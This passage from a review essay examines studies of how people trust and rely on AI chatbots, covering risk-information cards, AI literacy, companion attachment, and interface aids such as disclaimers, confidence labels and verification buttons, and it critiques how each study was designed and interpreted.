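| Health-specific against general cards | −0.26 (−0.46 to −0.05) | .021 | 0.06 (−0.14 to 0.27) | .689 |
| With against without an explanation of mechanisms | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) | .071 | −0.06 (−0.27 to 0.14) | .773 |

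People who had read cards gave chatbots an average trust score of 2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.13 for those who hadn't. Since 3 is neutral, the card readers slightly distrusted chatbots on average, while the others slightly trusted them. The card readers gave lower ratings on all four parts of the score: beliefs about chatbots, such as whether they are honest, and willingness to rely on them, share information with them and follow their advice.

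The health-specific cards lowered trust more than the general cards did, even though both used health conversations as examples. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people take a risk more seriously when it is framed around the way they use the chatbot. But the two kinds of card came from different lists of risks, and some of those on the health list may simply have been more alarming.

It is unclear whether explaining the mechanisms affected trust. The main test gave a p value of .071, and a second, rank-based test gave .046. The explanations also added more cards to read, so even a real effect might have come from spending longer on the subject.

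Confidence averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them. The interval for the difference runs from a drop of about 0.3 points to a rise of less than 0.1, so the cards almost certainly didn't make people much more confident on average.

Zhou and colleagues hoped that risk information would make people more confident that they could use chatbots safely, because people who feel able to deal with a risk are more likely to act on a warning. But someone who was sure she could use a chatbot safely for anything might have good reason to become less sure.

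### Two questions about knowledge

One of the two literacy questions was what best describes a large language model, and the right answer was that it predicts the next word from the previous ones. The other was how to treat information from a model when working on an assignment. The right answer was that the information isn't necessarily more trustworthy than internet sources and needs cross-checking.

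Among people who hadn't read any cards, those with the lowest objective literacy scores trusted chatbots most and were most confident about when to rely on them. Tully and colleagues likewise found that people with lower literacy were keener to use AI. The cards lowered trust most among people with low scores, and only people with high scores became more confident.

The published coefficients are 0.31 for trust (p = .033) and 0.42 for confidence (p = .001). If these are in points per right answer, as seems likely, they can be combined with the average effects and the average literacy score of 1.08 to estimate what the cards did at each score:

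Effect on trust ≈ −0.40 + 0.31 × (score − 1.08)

Effect on confidence ≈ −0.12 + 0.42 × (score − 1.08)

| Right answers | Approximate share of participants | Effect on trust | Effect on confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 18% | −0.7 points | −0.6 points |
| 1 | 56% | −0.4 points | −0.2 points |
| 2 | 26% | −0.1 points | +0.3 points |

The shares were calculated from the published mean and standard deviation of the scores. The fall in confidence among people who got neither question right is fairly clear. The gain among people who got both right has a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so it could be close to zero.

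Zhou and colleagues think that people need some knowledge of AI before they can use information about risks to make decisions. The design of the cards could also explain the result, because every card asked people whether they already knew what was on it. Someone who kept answering yes might well finish the exercise feeling more competent, without having learned anything about when to use a chatbot. One participant wrote of being concerned for other people but not much worried personally, "as I am aware of the risks in my own use".

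The test also had only two questions, each with four options, so someone guessing had a 44% chance of getting at least one right. Much of the evidence about how the least knowledgeable people feel without the cards comes from people in the comparison group who got neither right. If the scores were spread evenly across the groups, there were only about 21 of them.

The second question also overlaps with trust, because one of its wrong options was that a model's answers are generally more trustworthy than internet sources but still need checking. People who trust chatbots are more likely to choose that option, so the test itself partly creates the link between low literacy and high trust. The option also isn't obviously foolish, given how much bad health advice is on the internet.

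Besides AI literacy, the researchers looked at familiarity with language models, frequency of use, comfort with asking AI about health, and enjoyment of effortful thinking. Testing these five measures against two outcomes makes ten tests, though the paper's description of its methods mentions 15. After a standard correction for either number, only the result for literacy and confidence would remain significant. People who said they were familiar with language models didn't respond differently to the cards.

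### Why lower trust isn't calibration

Zhou and colleagues describe the fall in trust as a correction, in which the cards brought people with little knowledge closer to the calibration of people with more. But the experiment can't show whose trust was calibrated, because nobody scored the chatbot's answers as right or wrong, and participants didn't have to accept or reject any of them. The knowledgeable group may have trusted chatbots too much or too little, since a person can know that a model predicts words without knowing how often GPT-5.2 is right about pre-diabetes.

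The five scripted replies seem mostly sensible. The one about pre-diabetes explained the term, mentioned diet and exercise, and recommended talking to the doctor in detail. If most chatbot answers about health are this good, people who become less willing to follow any of them will miss good advice.

On the other hand, the reply about the arthritic knee suggested leading with the stronger leg on stairs. Physiotherapists usually teach this for going up, but teach patients to lead with the weaker leg coming down, so a patient who followed the tip in both directions could put extra load on the bad knee. The experiment could have tested discernment by asking people which parts of such a reply they would follow, which they would check, and where they would check them. Without that test, it is unclear whether the cards may have made people better at noticing the problem with the stair advice or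 just less willing to take any advice about knees.

The size of the effect is also hard to interpret because the comparison group didn't do a card exercise. The other participants had just looked at a series of bad answers, rated how much each risk mattered and written about what they had read. The researchers had introduced the study as being about general attitudes, but people who have read a stack of cards about chatbot failures can guess that they are expected to report less trust. A fairer test would give the comparison group an equally long set of cards on a neutral subject, or a mixture of good and bad answers in realistic proportions. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between health-specific and general cards, because both of those groups did the exercise.

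### Careful, but about what?

The comments help explain why trust fell without any gain in confidence. Many people already knew that chatbots make mistakes but had only a vague idea of what the mistakes looked like. One hadn't realised how convincing false information could be. Another thought some of the example replies were fine until the card explained what was wrong with them, and would presumably have missed similar problems in a real conversation.

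People usually concluded that they should be cautious and verify anything important, but they rarely said what they would verify or how. One wrote that "we can and should verify all important information before acting", which is good advice but would take up most of the time a chatbot saves. Another thought this unreliability made chatbots useless without a structured way of using them.

Many health warnings have an obvious response, such as quitting smoking, but people who accept that chatbots make mistakes still have to work out which answers to check, against which sources, and when to see a doctor instead. Zhou and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 127 papers in which frightening messages worked better when they came with information about how to respond. They suggest telling people a specific action to take for each risk, ideally while they are using the chatbot.

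Some examples created new misunderstandings. One participant saw a chatbot refer to a user's age and concluded that "it's collecting data unknowingly". Another took an example about privacy to mean that AI was "able to pull a real person's medical records". Both probably came away with less trust in AI and a worse understanding of how it works, yet their results would look like successes on a trust questionnaire.

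Others didn't believe the cards. One thought the example answers were much worse than those of any chatbot they had used, and another attributed the difference to paying $20 a month for ChatGPT. Some objected to the explanations of how chatbots work because their own chatbots sometimes gave sources or referred back to earlier messages. Many chatbots can now do both. Frequent users are probably the least likely to be convinced by outdated warnings.

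### Knowing better and wanting company

Participants also rated how comfortable they would feel using a chatbot and using an ordinary search engine for five kinds of task. The researchers subtracted the rating for search from the rating for the chatbot. This is how the cards changed the difference:

| Task | Effect of the cards, in standard deviations | p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answering medical questions | −0.29 | .006 |
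| Help with living with a condition or impairment | −0.30 | .008 |
| Therapeutic support for low mood or anxiety | −0.25 | .055 |
| Advice on a healthy lifestyle | −0.11 | .441 |
| Emotional companionship | −0.07 | .596 |

Companionship was the only task for which every group preferred chatbots to search, with or without the cards.

This seems to fit an argument in *I know very well, but all the same…*, an essay published in November 2026 by 4TU.Ethics, the ethics centre of four Dutch technical universities. The essay responds to people who recommend AI literacy, such as the researcher Olivia Guest and her colleagues. It argues that knowing a chatbot is a mechanism is necessary but doesn't protect anyone from harmful attachment, because the problem often lies in what people want, which knowledge doesn't change. The essay opens with the example of Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary. She had watched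 him work for months on ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that imitated a therapist, and knew what it was, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

The story is weaker evidence than it seems, because people also want privacy when they write a diary, and they don't think the diary understands them.

The result for companionship is also weak support. A search engine only returns a list of links, so people can prefer a chatbot for company without being attached to it. A comparison with phoning a friend would be more informative. The measure is also the difference between people's comfort with chatbots and with search engines, so it wouldn't change if the cards reduced both equally. Zhou and colleagues didn't report a test of whether the cards had less effect for companionship than for medical questions, and the intervals for the two overlap. People may also have seen no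 conflict between the cards and their preference, since a chatbot that gets facts about medicines wrong can still be pleasant to talk to.

Studies of people who use chatbots as companions are more directly relevant to the argument. In interviews for *Digital Companionship* (2025), most users of the AI companion app Replika described emotional connections at least as strong as those with people, but clearly distinguished the chatbot from a human being. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) borrows the term "dual consciousness" from the psychologists Smith, Bradbury and Karney for knowing that a chatbot can't truly care while still feeling connected to it. So this knowledge doesn't rule out attachment. It might still make attachment rarer or weaker, but interviews with attached users can't show whether it does, because they exclude anyone whom the knowledge kept from becoming attached.

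Experiments that change what people believe about a chatbot suggest that those beliefs affect how they respond to it. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, describes research in which people shared more about themselves with a chatbot, and found it more supportive, when they thought it was a person. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, told all 46 participants that they were about to meet an AI, but described it to half as having a deep mind and emotions and to the other half as a program with neither. After 15 minutes of conversation, the first group saw more potential for feeling in step with it and cared for (p = .04), but no more potential for being inspired or fulfilled by it.

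The sample was small, and checks gave only tentative evidence that the descriptions had changed people's beliefs. Participants were using the chatbot for the first time, and only two of them regularly used an AI companion. A description may affect people's first impressions of a chatbot more than it affects someone who has used one for a year.

There is also evidence that desire plays a role. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), people talked to Replika for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. Those who most wanted someone to talk to at the start were more inclined to see the chatbot as humanlike (a correlation of 0.40), while loneliness made no difference (0.03). People's initial beliefs about AI, such as how capable it is of acting for itself, also predicted how humanlike they found it. The essay therefore contrasts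 desire and belief too sharply, since both seem to play a part. The study measured how humanlike the chatbot seemed, which isn't the same as attachment to it.

New York and California now require some chatbots to remind users regularly that they aren't human. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises an opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who doubt that these reminders will stop users from becoming attached. They think many people confide in a chatbot because they know it isn't human and won't judge them, so a reminder could encourage them to confide more, or make an isolated person feel more alone. Nobody has established how often either effect occurs, so they call for research on when to send reminders and when to pause them.

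To test the essay's argument directly, researchers could recruit people who are about to start using a companion chatbot, teach half of them how it produces affectionate replies, and teach the rest something else. After checking that the first group had learned something, they would follow both groups for several weeks. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) offers some suitable measures. Its participants rated each week how sad they were that their conversations were over, and at the end they could either say goodbye to the AI or leave at once. If the lesson improved the first group's knowledge but they were just as sad and as likely to say goodbye as the second group, the essay's argument would have much better support than the example of Weizenbaum's secretary provides.

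## Help shown beside each answer

Even a good lesson can't show people which of a chatbot's future answers will be wrong. Developers can instead put help beside each answer, such as a confidence score, a counter-argument or a link to a source. The Estonian students rejected more right answers after their lesson. Ideally, help beside each answer would lead people to reject more wrong answers without that side effect.

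### Students who ignored correct advice

Researchers usually design such help to reduce over-reliance, but under-reliance can be the more common mistake. In *Do Students Rely on AI?*, Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) analysed 315 conversations between ChatGPT and 182 students at an American university in autumn 2023. The students spent 30 minutes on a quiz in subjects such as chemistry and economics, with ChatGPT in place of the human peers they normally practised with.

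The researchers asked four yes-or-no questions about each conversation: whether ChatGPT's replies were correct, whether they addressed what the student had asked, whether the student followed them, and whether the student's final quiz answer was right. Because they counted every incorrect reply as irrelevant too, there are 12 possible combinations rather than 16. GPT-4o answered the first three questions, and on a set of test cases it agreed with human experts more than 85% of the time.

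In 46 conversations (14.6%), students ignored correct, relevant advice and then got the quiz question wrong. In only 13 (4.1%) did they follow incorrect advice and get it wrong. (A note under the table of results also gives 46 as the number of students who followed correct but irrelevant advice to a wrong answer. The table itself gives 1, and only that figure makes the categories add up to 315.)

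Zheng and colleagues conclude that students did not over-rely on AI. But ChatGPT was wrong in only 56 conversations, so students had few chances to follow bad advice. Regrouping the 12 categories gives a different picture:

| ChatGPT's advice | Conversations | Students followed it | Quiz answer right if they followed it | Quiz answer right if they didn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct and relevant | 212 | 131 (62%) | 65 of 131 (50%) | 35 of 81 (43%) |
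| Correct but irrelevant | 47 | 2 (4%) | 1 of 2 | 6 of 45 (13%) |
| Incorrect | 56 | 30 (54%) | 17 of 30 (57%) | 9 of 26 (35%) |

Students followed 54% of ChatGPT's incorrect advice and ignored 38% of its correct, relevant advice. They were therefore more likely to over-rely on incorrect advice than to under-rely on correct advice, but under-reliance was more common overall because ChatGPT was usually right. The same will happen with any fairly accurate chatbot whose users are at all sceptical.

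It's less clear that ignoring good advice hurt the students' results much. Those who followed it were right 50% of the time, compared with 43% for those who didn't, and students who followed incorrect advice did slightly better than either group. These differences could be due to chance. The labels also describe whether ChatGPT answered the student's own question correctly, not whether it solved the quiz problem. In two conversations, for example, ChatGPT gave the correct formula for entropy, heat divided by temperature. One student divided by 293 and was right, while the other divided by 20, apparently forgetting to convert Celsius to kelvin.

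### Disclaimers, highlighting and unfinished answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) reports a later experiment that compared three kinds of help. The researchers gave 400 people two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and two photographs of jars whose beans they had to count by eye. People first answered alone, then read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was good or bad.

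A control group saw the plain advice. A second group saw the same advice with a disclaimer reminding them to verify it and adapt it to their problem. A third group saw the advice with red or pink highlighting on words where the model's uncertainty was high. A fourth group got the reasoning without the final answer, which they had to work out for themselves.

These are the results for the logic questions, counting only cases in which a person's first answer differed from the advice. Discernment, d′ and c are calculated from the published rates, treating each group as one person:

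| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Discernment | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 points | 0.36 | +0.13 |
| Unfinished answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points | 0.53 | +0.06 |

Highlighting mostly made people less willing to accept advice, right or wrong. It cut acceptance of wrong advice by 18 points and of right advice by 14, although the drop for right advice was not statistically significant. The unfinished answer struck a better balance between rejecting wrong advice and accepting right advice, but on the jar questions it made people less likely to move towards good advice at all (67% did, compared with 91% of the control group).

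The disclaimer did best on the logic questions. Bo and colleagues judged overall success by dividing the acceptance rate for right advice by the rate for wrong advice. Only the disclaimer improved this ratio significantly (p = .04). The ratio can mislead, though, because it also rises when people just become stricter about all advice. In the invented example of the lecture on chatbot failures, the ratio would rise from 80 ÷ 50 = 1.6 to 50 ÷ 20 = 2.5, although people were no better at telling right advice from wrong.

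The disclaimer's 17-point gain in discernment doesn't have that problem, but its margin of error is roughly 20 points, and the disclaimer did not clearly help with the jars. The disclaimer was also the same under every answer, like the usual "AI can make mistakes" line, so it didn't indicate which advice was wrong. Perhaps it prompted people to reread the logic questions, which contained everything they needed to check the advice, while a photograph of a jar gave them much less to check.

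### Arguments for people who trust too little or too much

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, gave people different arguments depending on how much they trusted the AI at that moment. Graduates answered school science questions with two options, and doctors chose among four diagnoses for invented patients. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and a confidence percentage, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

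Most of the experiments used a simulated AI that was right 71% of the time, or 64% in an overconfident version. Trust predicted what people did on the next problem. When doctors and the AI disagreed at first, doctors with high trust switched to 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

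When someone's trust was below 5, the researchers added a few sentences supporting the AI's answer. This reduced under-reliance in those moments by 13% to 31%, depending on the task and the version of the AI, and improved the accuracy of people's final decisions by 10% to 19%. When trust was above 8, the researchers added one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. This reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% and improved accuracy by 8% to 20%.

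Timing seems to have mattered. The doctors became less accurate when they saw supporting arguments for every answer, whatever their level of trust. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who saw an argument every time stopped trusting the arguments because many were misleading. Showing both kinds of argument, each at the appropriate level of trust, gave the best results.

The researchers then replaced the simulation with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that was old by 2026. Thirty people used it with the adaptive arguments and 30 without:

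| | Without arguments | With arguments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under-reliance when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Over-reliance when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Under-reliance plus over-reliance, at both extremes of trust | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| Accuracy at both extremes of trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The third row can be converted into discernment. Under-reliance is 100% minus the share of right answers people accept, so:

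Discernment = 100 − (under-reliance + over-reliance)

Discernment therefore rose from 16.5 points to 31.8, so people did more than shift their threshold for accepting answers. The accuracy figures seem to cover only questions on which the person and the model first disagreed. Each question had two options, so either the person or the model had to be right, and choosing at random would have given 50% accuracy.

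The model's method may explain some of the gain. It reasoned through each question ten times and gave the most common answer. The counter-argument shown to people with high trust came from an attempt that had reached the other answer, so it could appear only if the ten attempts disagreed. Seeing one therefore suggested that the answer was less reliable, although the confidence percentage gave similar information.

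The gain may also be smaller than it looks. Random assignment made the two groups comparable, but not the moments when people in them had high or low trust. If a good argument raises someone's trust from 4 to 6, her next answer no longer counts as a low-trust one, and the people left in that category may differ from those in the control group. When an explanation appeared, people also had to wait 15 seconds before deciding. In a separate experiment, a 10-second pause with no argument was enough to reduce over-reliance among people with high trust. Showing people with low trust an "AI is thinking" message for 10 seconds did not reduce their under-reliance, so they seem to have needed a reason to reconsider.

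This would be hard to copy in ordinary chatbots, which don't ask for a trust rating after every answer. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from people's behaviour, their best method's estimates had a correlation of only 0.51 with the real ratings. High or low trust can also be justified. The doctors were right 74% of the time without help, slightly more often than the AI, so some of them had good reason to prefer their own diagnosis.

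### Confidence labels and source icons

A confidence label is simpler because everyone can see the same one. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American adults one screenshot of a chatbot correctly or incorrectly answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Beneath the answer, some people saw a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), or icons for sources. Others saw icons along with wording that expressed high or low confidence, and a control group saw only the answer.

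People could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. Those who saw some indication of confidence gave right answers an average accuracy rating of 3.77 out of 5 and wrong ones 3.62. The indication was a word or number that the researchers had assigned regardless of whether the answer was right, but it made just as much difference to the ratings, with high-confidence answers averaging 3.77 and low-confidence ones 3.62. In a separate survey of 1,000 chatbot users, 95% were at least somewhat confident that they could judge a chatbot's accuracy.

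High confidence appeared on wrong answers as well as right ones, so these labels could raise or lower acceptance but couldn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Labels that always matched the truth would have doubled the rating gap between right and wrong answers to about 0.3 points, if the two effects add up, as the data suggest. That gap is still small, and people rated even the low-confidence answers above the middle of the scale.

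Before people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator had a small effect on trust. Confidence labels and source icons got higher trust ratings than percentages, by 0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations, but none of the indicators differed significantly from showing no indicator. After people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator had no detectable effect, and trust was 1.94 standard deviations higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

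Someone who already knows the answer doesn't need an indicator, so this loss of effect isn't a serious criticism of the indicators. It does show how much more people respond to finding out the answer than to a clue. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports two experiments in which people repeatedly used an AI assistant. When the researchers told them after each conversation whether it had been right, they adjusted how much they relied on it. Without this feedback, repeated use didn't change their reliance, although their opinions of the assistants varied somewhat with how helpful the assistants were.

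After people found out whether an answer was correct, trust fell further on average among those who had seen high confidence (0.57 points) than among those who had seen low confidence (0.41 points). Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious labels may be safer for this reason. But a chatbot that marks too many good answers as doubtful would encourage under-reliance, and the experiment can't show how harmful that would be because nobody had to act on the answer.

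They also write that confidence indicators seemed less effective for medical questions. People trusted the medical answers less, but the difference in trust between high and low confidence indicators didn't vary significantly by topic, so the evidence for this claim is weak.

### A button for checking an answer

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested whether people would check an answer if the chatbot made it easy. The 477 participants were told they were trying out a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one prompt from a list and got misinformation back, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

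People found the false information more credible when the assistant was highly conversational than when it was less so. Liao and Sundar think this is because people were less inclined to see the highly conversational assistant as mechanical and without human judgement. Their earlier conference abstract attributed the effect to a feeling of social presence instead, so the explanation is less certain than the effect itself.

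The researchers also varied the help. Some people saw only a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others had a button for checking whether evidence supported the answer. Clicking it was optional for some and compulsory for the rest. A control group had no help. The icon alone didn't lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked the button. Nearly half of those who had the choice clicked it.

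People who chose to check may already have been suspicious, so the difference between clickers and non-clickers doesn't prove that checking lowered their trust. Comparing everyone who had the compulsory button with everyone who had none is a fairer test. Lower trust was the right response because every answer was false, so the experiment can't show whether the button would help people tell true answers from false ones. It might, if checking a true answer also made people more willing to accept it.

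Huang and Hong's study, *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, offers some support for this. In it, 15 people judged ChatGPT's answers about health with and without web search results. With the results, they overlooked fewer correct answers but took about twice as long and accepted slightly more wrong ones. Search results may have made people more accepting in general, but 15 people are too few to tell.

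### What people need to know to use the help

Readers need to know what a figure such as "85% confident" refers to. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, and some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the interview.

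People could have misunderstood the red highlighting in Bo and colleagues' experiment in a similar way. Red marked words to which the model gave a probability below about 37%, and pink marked those below about 61%. A model can give a word a low probability because several others would do just as well, as with "roughly" and "about". People who took the colour as a sign of factual error would sometimes have doubted an accurate sentence. The researchers explained that the colours meant uncertainty, but not how they had calculated it.

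Users also need some idea of how often the chatbot is right. In an invented example, a chatbot is right 95% of the time and marks 10% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones as low-confidence. Out of 1,000 answers, it would mark 95 right ones and 30 wrong ones. A marked answer would still be right 76% of the time, so it would be sensible to check it. Someone who rejected every marked answer would discard about three right answers for each wrong one.

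Checking a source takes different knowledge. The reader has to find the relevant passage, see whether it supports the claim, and judge whether the source is any good. Some of Warren and colleagues' interviewees had followed links to pages that didn't exist, and one admitted she probably wouldn't check if she were in a rush. Interviewees preferred to see the relevant excerpt beside the answer. This would have helped with the wrong answer about the blood-pressure drug, which gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg, because anyone could have spotted the difference without knowing any pharmacology. But an excerpt from a textbook wouldn't have helped the student who divided by 20, because the formula was right and the student needed to know the temperature had to be in kelvin.
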